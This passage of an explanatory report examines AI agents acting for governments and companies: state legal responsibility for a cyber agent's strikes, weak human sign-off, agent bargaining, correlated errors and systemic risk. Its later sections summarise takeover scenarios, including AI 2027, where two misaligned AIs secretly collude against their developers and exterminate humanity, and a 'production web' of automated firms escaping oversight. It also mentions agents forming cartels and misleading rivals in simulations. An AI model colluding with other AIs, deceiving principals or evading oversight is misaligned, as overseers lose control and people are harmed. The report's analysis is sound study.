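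The conduct of any state organ is an act of the state under Article 4, whether the organ is a minister or a village mayor. Under the commentary, an organ can be any natural or legal person, such as an office holder, a department or a commission. Software is none of these, but the military cyber command that runs A's agent is an organ, and the agent is its tool, much like a missile.

A government could blur this distinction by giving software an official title. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so it still operated under a person who was an organ of the state.

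Scholars disagree about how well these rules cover AI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in which the rules for online platforms exclude states and the laws of war assume human operators. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, conclude that if a military cyber command fields a system, attribution doesn't depend on who or what carried out the action. They have the better argument on this point, since states have long been responsible for what their armed forces do with machines. The vacuum is more plausible where a court wants to punish an individual.

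Under the Commission's Article 7 (unrelated to the treaty rule with the same number), a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in their official capacity. A might therefore be responsible even if it had ordered the agent never to act outside A's own network. In 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had tried to extort money from a French national named Caire and, when that failed, had taken him to a barracks and shot him. The officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that the state had given them.

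A government answers for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. Spain defended a rule like this in 1898 by pointing out that victims could rarely prove what orders an official had received. The same reasoning fits an AI agent that disables a foreign server with its military login, even though the agent isn't a person with an official capacity. Without such a rule for agents, a government could blame almost any cyberattack on a malfunction.

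### Whether the damage was unlawful

B also has to show that A broke an obligation, and governments disagree about which cyber operations break one. France says an intrusion alone can violate sovereignty, while Britain doesn't recognize a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. But Britain has said that disrupting essential medical services could break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

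A could defend the strike as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Except in urgent cases, A would have to ask B to stop first. If A wrongly concluded that B had broken the law, A would be responsible for the strike, as the Articles contain no general excuse for honest mistakes.

This should affect when a defensive agent strikes. In the earlier cyber example, an attack would cost the defender 100 and disabling the intruder's servers would cost 20, so it was worth responding whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. Suppose the defender also has to pay 40 in compensation if no attack was coming. If p is the chance of an attack, responding is now better only if

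100p > 20 + 40(1 − p), which means p > 43%.

If the defender expects to pay compensation in only half of such cases, the threshold is 33%. A government that ignores compensation when it sets its agent's mandate will therefore have an agent that strikes too readily. A government that expects never to pay has little reason to correct this.

States sometimes pay without accepting responsibility. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, but admitted no legal liability. B could ask for a similar settlement if A had not accepted the ICJ's authority.

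Developers might try to build legal limits into the agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) for "treaty-following AI", which would obey its principal but refuse actions that violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, the agent would reason about whether the action was legal. *Mind The Gap* questions whether a model can do this. Even if it can, it would have to choose between the French and British views of sovereignty, a choice its government would presumably want to make itself.

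### When a company built the agent

Attribution becomes harder if a private company runs the agent. The table applies the Commission's rules to four arrangements.

| Who runs the agent | Is the damage an act of country A? |
|---|---|
| A's cyber command, using a model it rents | Yes |
| A company to which A's law gives public powers over network defense | Yes, when it uses those powers, even against instructions |
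| A contractor without public powers | Only if A instructed, directed or controlled the operation |
| A company striking back on its own initiative | Usually no, unless A adopts the act as its own |

The test for contractors is hard to meet. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels, but that this didn't make it responsible for all their conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. The International Law Commission adds that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders doesn't generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

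A government could therefore reduce its legal exposure by having a contractor, rather than its own cyber command, run the agent, even if the software and the target were the same. B could still argue that A had given the contractor public powers or had failed to prevent an attack from its territory, but both arguments need more evidence than a claim against the cyber command would.

Suppose A's cyber command rents the agent, and the provider installs an overnight update that makes it more aggressive. If the agent then causes damage, that is still A's act, because the cyber command was running the agent. A must stop the violation and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it won't happen again. A can switch the agent off, but it can't retrain a model it doesn't own, so any assurance about future behavior depends on the provider. If the provider's home government had ordered the update,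 B might have a claim against that government too.

States have made stricter rules for some technologies. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. No comparable treaty covers AI agents. Such a treaty could settle the problem of updates by making the deploying state pay and leaving it to recover the money from its provider.

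### Who answers at home

Even if A compensates B, A's own citizens may never learn who made the decision. For a government to be accountable at home, someone has to be able to explain the decision, someone has to be able to reverse it, and someone has to risk losing their job over it. AI agents make all three harder. To explain a decision, the operators may have only logs and the agent's stated reasons, which can be misleading, while the people who know the model best work for the provider. A legislature can reverse some decisions, for example by refusing to ratify the tariff deal, but it can't restore the hospital's records with a vote.

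Ministers sometimes lose office over decisions that involved software. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. But unlike those parents, who could vote in Dutch elections, the patients in B can't vote in A. The captain of the *Vincennes* kept his command and later received a medal for his service.

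Criminal courts may not fill this gap. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Malik and colleagues point out that an earlier tribunal, in the *Blaškić* case, rejected a similar "should have known" standard under its own rules. It required that the commander have information that gave notice of the crimes, not just awareness of any risk. A commander who knows only what an agent could do might therefore escape conviction under the tribunal's standard, and an agent that acts in seconds may produce no warning. Under either standard, courts would also have to treat software as if it were a subordinate.

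Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm who was responsible for the deployment and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could hold a closed session to question the staff who carried out the review, on the theory that a false story is harder to maintain under questioning than on paper. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this theory.

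A comparison of committees in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, because the laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. The same study looked back at three cyber operations and reported that no legislature had reviewed any of them beforehand. The three included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Stuxnet and NotPetya weren't AI agents, but both spread by themselves after their release.

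The proposal wouldn't clearly cover A's grid agent, because it excludes purely defensive tools. A government could describe an agent that strikes back as defensive and never notify anyone. The exclusion would make more sense if it covered only agents that can't act outside their own country's networks.

### What governments have agreed about human decisions

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the November 2026 understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on military AI, both given by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a television interview. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow A's agent to disable a few servers by itself.

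The understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the two presidents' talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. The understanding isn't a treaty under the Vienna Convention, which covers only written agreements. Spoken promises can also bind states, as the ICJ's predecessor ruled in 1933 about a Norwegian foreign minister's oral assurance on Greenland. But a treasury secretary's two versions of a private conversation are weak evidence that either president meant to take on a legal duty, so the understanding is better seen as a political signal.

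The UN talks on autonomous weapons produced a written result but no binding rule. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that same month. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered existing law sufficient.

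The parties agreed on 21 November that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners said the decision only delays the problem by two years.

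Even a binding treaty might not cover the two cases involving A and B. The Geneva talks concern lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. An agent that negotiates tariffs is clearly outside that category, and one that disables servers probably is too, even if patients die as a result.

### Whether a human signature gives control

A rule that a human must be involved is easy to satisfy formally without giving the human much control. Suppose country A's agent considers 30 responses to an intrusion and shows the minister three. The first disables country B's servers, the second adds sanctions, and the third also expels diplomats. The minister picks the mildest and signs. The decision is legally the minister's, but all three options disable the servers, and the minister may not know that the agent also considered just blocking the intruder.

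Time can limit control just as much. Suppose an official has an hour to approve 60 actions, three of which are mistakes. If checking one properly takes ten minutes, the official can check only six. Choosing those six at random, they will find 0.3 mistakes on average and approve the other 2.7. An agent could help the official choose better by marking the proposals it is least certain about, but not if it is confident about the mistakes. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

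This danger has already appeared with older weapons. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the human operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The share of proposals that officials reject is a poor measure of their control. An official who approves everything might have an excellent agent or might not be reading. Airports deal with the same problem by occasionally inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A government could plant flawed proposals in exercises. If officials caught only 4 of 20 planted proposals, they would probably approve about 80% of the flawed proposals in their real work.

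A second test would show whether the agent's choice of options steers officials' decisions. Some officials would get the agent's shortlist, and others would get only the underlying evidence and work out their own options. If the two groups often chose differently, the agent would be making much of the decision, even if the officials working from the evidence alone didn't always choose better.

When officials fail these tests, a government could give them fewer decisions and more time for each, or have a separate team prepare an alternative that the agent never saw. For decisions that must take seconds, people can keep control only by setting narrow limits in advance, such as letting the agent block intruders but not touch foreign servers. The official who sets those limits would be the one to explain them to the legislature.

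## What many such dealings could do to economies and world politics

An agent that overpays for shelving costs one retailer some money, but millions of agents making deals every day for companies, governments and private citizens could have much larger effects. Nobody has observed such an economy, so the main accounts of it are scenarios, supported by theory and a few experiments. The outcomes they describe range from neighbors settling pollution disputes among themselves to human extinction.

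### What cheap bargaining could achieve

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if one party's activity harmed another and bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on the outcome worth most to them in total, whichever of them the law favored.

Suppose a factory's fumes cost 1,000 households $30 a year each, and a filter that prevents this harm would cost the factory $20,000 a year. The filter is worth buying because the harm totals $30,000 a year. If the households have a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter because compensating them would cost more. If the factory has a right to pollute, each household could pay it $25 a year to install the filter, and everyone would gain. But if arranging the deal takes each household an hour that it values at $15, the total cost is $15,000, more than the first year's gain of $10,000, and the households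 may never start. Agents that did the work for 50 cents per household would cut that cost to $500.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could make such deals so easy to reach that they replace many regulations. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a family with an asthmatic child has its agent charge diesel trucks for entering the street, and each truck's agent either pays or takes another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to get to the hospital, the agents drop the charge and clear the way. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price.

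This vision needs a strong state to set in law who starts with which rights and to enforce the deals in court. Krier also suggests that governments could subsidize agents for people who can't afford them. The state still has to ban some things outright, since nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen.

Easier communication doesn't remove private information, however. Suppose a developer would pay up to $240,000 in total to three homeowners, whose minimum prices are $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. Krier proposes that owners state their minimums privately and all receive the same price, to stop them from gaining by exaggerating, but the third owner could still gain. If all three must agree, the common price has to be at least $60,000, so the first two owners gain nothing by exaggerating a little. The third could claim $75,000, and the developer would still pay the total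 of $225,000.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990) proved that when everyone has to consent and only each person knows what a project is worth to them, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project can fall toward zero as the group grows. Krier suggests taxing owners on the price they state, and making residents who block a project compensate the people who lose out as a result. Either might work, but a government would probably have to impose it, so the hardest cases would not be settled by voluntary bargaining alone.

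In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make better market designs practical. One such design is deferred acceptance, a matching procedure from 1962. Job seekers apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The procedure needs long rankings that few people would bother to write, but an agent could produce them from a conversation.

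The rankings would have to be accurate, though. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which agents search for partners on people's behalf. If many traits matter, even small errors in how the agents represent people can make a search through unlimited candidates worse than meeting two people in person. In Anthropic's book-swapping market, the agents' rankings were not much better than guesses.

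Another hopeful proposal is to design agent markets deliberately. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. For example, two people's agents might try to book the same holiday apartment. One could give way in exchange for an agent currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. The paper also proposes "mission economies", in which markets direct many agents' efforts toward a shared goal.

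A separate currency could also help keep a crash in agent markets from spreading to the rest of the economy. But a completely sealed market would be useless, and no single company or government controls how closely agent markets connect to ordinary ones. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect that, without joint action, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the ordinary economy.

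### How an economy could drift away from people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies. It begins when technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't adopt the software fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities make deals with each other faster than people can, and eventually need nothing from companies outside the web. They replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.

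People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Regulators can't follow deals made in digital currencies, and the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

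Critch tells this story in three versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries loosen theirs or fall behind. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps pushing toward faster production. Critch therefore argues that fixing or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

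No agent in the story openly disobeys an order, but the companies' goals have still gone wrong. The companies roughly maximize production, and Critch describes their true objectives as opaque products of training. If the agents still served shareholders faithfully, the companies would presumably pay out profits, and shareholders would spend some of the money on food and clean water.

Boards could give up some oversight of their companies even if their AI agents did what they asked. Suppose a monthly board review slows a company enough to cost it 5% of its sales. All the boards might prefer that every company keep its review, but each would gain by dropping its own, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

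A mathematical model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh summarize, ends in a similar way. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some faulty machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from good ones. In every stable outcome, the faulty machines spread and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that market prices alone might not prevent this, but it gives little evidence about whether real owners could spot the faulty machines.

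Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to politics and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had reasons to keep people reasonably well off. If AI replaces people in these roles, those reasons weaken. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

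Some oil-rich governments need little tax from their citizens, so they offer a partial test of this argument. Many of them are autocratic, which fits. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive when citizens lose economic leverage.

### A treaty between two AIs

In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, the AI systems deliberately work against people. By 2028, a fictional American company has a vastly superhuman AI called Agent-5, and a Chinese company has a somewhat weaker one. Both AIs have acquired goals that their developers didn't intend, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its country's military about the other country's new weapons, and both countries start a huge arms buildup.

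In the scenario AI 2027, the United States and China agree in 2029 to end their arms buildup. Their AIs have proposed that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants everyone to flourish. The countries switch their chips to it under international monitoring. But the AIs have made the deal for themselves, since neither wanted to fight the other, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

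The story assumes that AI quickly becomes superhuman, acquires harmful goals and defeats the systems meant to monitor it. It also assumes that governments let the AIs help design how the treaty is verified. Inspectors could then confirm which program was running on the chips without knowing whose interests it served. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of control between two agents that cooperate very well.

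There is little evidence that two AI agents would secretly make deals against both of their principals. AI agents have formed cartels in business simulations, but those cartels served the agents' principals at others' expense. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models often misled their rivals. None of these experiments tested for secret deals against both principals.

*AI 2027* also has a less disastrous ending, in which the American company discovers the problem and slows down. In December 2027, the two countries consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspection body. Both have worked on ways to enforce a deal, but neither wants to appear to give in or trusts inspections to keep the other honest, so they do nothing. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as one of many possible futures. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial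 general intelligence, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

A deal can suit both principals and still do more harm than good. Suppose the retailer and the shelving maker agree on night deliveries, which save them $4,000 a year. The trucks wake 200 households, each of which would pay $30 a year to avoid the noise. The harm is $6,000 a year, more than the deal saves, even though both agents have done their jobs well. If the households had a right to quiet and agents to defend it, they would ask for $6,000 a year to accept the noise, and the trucks would come during the day.

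Poorer households might accept $10 each because they need the money, even if the noise bothers them just as much. The companies would pay them $2,000 in total and keep the trucks running at night. Krier gives a similar example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. He would let democratic politics decide who holds which rights to begin with. People who haven't been born yet can't instruct an agent, so someone else would have to decide what to ask for on their behalf.

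Agents can also overwhelm the people they contact. Suppose 1,000 job seekers each send 10 applications, and employers spend $2 reading each one, or $20,000 in total. If agents send 100 for each person, employers spend $200,000 to fill the same jobs. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. A fee of $2 per application would make applicants consider the cost they impose, but it would deter poor applicants most.

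### Many agents on a few models

Mistakes matter less when agents make them independently. Suppose 100 retailers each use an agent with a 5% chance of misreading a supplier's notice as a sign of a shortage. If the agents err independently, about five retailers will overorder, and the chance that 20 or more do so is about one in 10 million. If all the agents run on one model and err together, the average number of mistakes is the same, but 5% of the time the supplier faces a rush of orders from all 100 retailers at once.

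Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' shared mistakes can distort prices. If a market is large and agents' mistakes are independent and unbiased, prices will still reflect what people want. But if many agents favor the same marketplace or fall for the same trick, prices may stop doing so.

Using models from different providers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, in one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different providers.

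In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market, agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses, with 100 customers and 300 businesses in some experiments. The best models came close to the ideal result when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer did. Businesses in such a market would have more reason to invest in speed than in quality.

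A company has little reason to prevent correlated errors. If one model errs 4% of the time and the others err 6% of the time, each company does best to choose the first, even though sharing a model makes the companies more likely to fail simultaneously. A regulator or a large marketplace would therefore have to watch how many participants rely on the same model.

### Reactions faster than correction

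The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to each other faster than people could intervene. US share prices were already down about 4% that day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

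The regulators found that at 2:32 p.m. an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. It was in effect an agent with a goal but without two important limits, on price and time.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. For example, if other investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, a target of 9% of volume means selling 900. If fast traders add 30,000 by trading among themselves, the target rises to 3,600, even though there are hardly any new buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased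 their holdings by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the contracts' price then stabilized and recovered. The prices of many individual shares were still disrupted. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% different from those moments earlier, some at a penny or less, and the exchanges later canceled them. By about 3 p.m., most prices had returned to sensible levels.

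Tomašev and colleagues describe trading algorithms as the trigger of the 2010 flash crash, while Hadfield and Koh write that the algorithms probably made it worse. The official findings fit the second account better, since a person chose the settings of the sell program and traders were already nervous. Hadfield and Koh put the losses at about $1 trillion over 15 minutes, but much of that value returned the same day.

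Negotiated supply contracts are harder to pause than futures trading because no single exchange can stop everyone for five seconds. A marketplace may also have no right to cancel completed deals, as Quoine discovered. But steel and shelving take days to move, which gives people time to notice a strange order. The risk would grow if companies adopted what Tomašev and colleagues call high-frequency negotiation, in which agents constantly renegotiate for slightly better terms. In a military crisis, governments have no exchange that can pause their agents, and they cannot cancel a missile strike.

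### Advantages that grow

One bad price, like those people with weaker agents got in Project Deal, rarely matters much, but a lasting disadvantage can. Suppose two companies start at the same size and reinvest all their profits. If a better agent lets one earn 10% a year instead of 8%, it will be 20% larger than the other after 10 years and 73% larger after 30.

Growth could also improve the larger company's agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a loop in which agents produce data as they work, the data makes them better, and the company copies each improvement to all its agents. Firms run by people find it harder to coordinate as they grow, but agents can exchange information almost instantly. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries. Hadfield and Koh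 add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't always hurt consumers.

Other forces could narrow the gap. Software is cheap to copy, and Shahidi and colleagues expect diminishing returns from running an agent on more computing power. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

The comparison with phones works for some tasks but not others. A good-enough agent can find a reliable supplier no matter who else is looking. But when two firms divide a fixed surplus, each wants a better agent than the other's. Suppose the surplus is 20, and a premium agent costs 3 and wins its owner an extra 5 against an ordinary one. If both firms use ordinary agents, each gets 10. If only one buys a premium agent, it gets 15 − 3 = 12 and the other gets 5. If both buy one, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. Each firm does better by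 buying one whatever the other does, so both buy and end up worse off than with ordinary agents, while the provider earns 6.

### What economics can and cannot predict

Economists can work out what would happen if agents had particular goals and information. They can identify the conditions under which mistakes cancel out, cartels survive or large firms take over, so that regulators know what to measure.

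But Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what today's agents are trying to achieve, because training produces goals that people can't inspect. Findings about one model may not apply to the next. Small differences between agents and people can also have large effects when many agents interact. Models of financial and supply-chain crises usually begin with a full description of how each participant behaves, and economists don't have one for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh therefore mostly ask questions rather than make forecasts, and treat the outcome as something people can still shape.

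Earlier predictions have been wrong, which is also a reason for caution. According to Shahidi and colleagues, many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers because shoppers could easily compare prices. Large differences persisted because sellers made their products harder to compare and people still had limited time to search. Agents can search for longer than people, but sellers could respond by hiding the true price in more elaborate ways.

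### Reasons to doubt the scenarios

All of these scenarios would happen only if agents handled a large share of economic or political decisions, and companies may take a long time to give them that many. When factories adopted electricity, owners had to redesign buildings and work routines around it. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, and passed half only around 1920. Software spreads much faster than wiring, but companies still have to clean up their data, rewrite contracts and decide who may approve what. Even on Keelvar's platform, supplier agents take part in only a small share of events.

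Existing institutions can also block either future. Large platforms can refuse access to outside agents, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's, or steer shoppers toward their own. A city council that controls building permits may not want to give that power to a coalition of homeowners' agents. Krier acknowledges the deeper problem that whoever holds political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. Krier hopes that automated audits would make abuse more visible, but a government that controls the auditors could switch the audits off.

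The same powers could interrupt the production web. Critch assumes that cheap goods would protect the companies from antitrust cases, but a legislature could change the law to cover other harms. Governments also control land, water rights and power grids, which automated companies would need long before they could defend themselves. Critch replies that governments compete too, so a country that acts alone may lose business to one that doesn't. International tax competition shows this pressure is real, but most rich countries still tax companies and limit pollution.

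Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. A scenario that needs five independent steps, each with a 70% chance, has only about a 17% chance of happening. *AI 2027* depends on a long chain of steps, and one of its premises soon needed changing. It describes a single dominant American company, but AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two rivals only a month behind, to reflect the state of the industry at the start of 2026.

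Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a danger look too small, because several routes may lead to a similar outcome. If there were three independent routes, each with a 17% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 43%. This is the logic behind Critch's three versions of the production web. But those versions are far from independent because they all depend on the same competitive pressure, and weakening it would make all three less likely.
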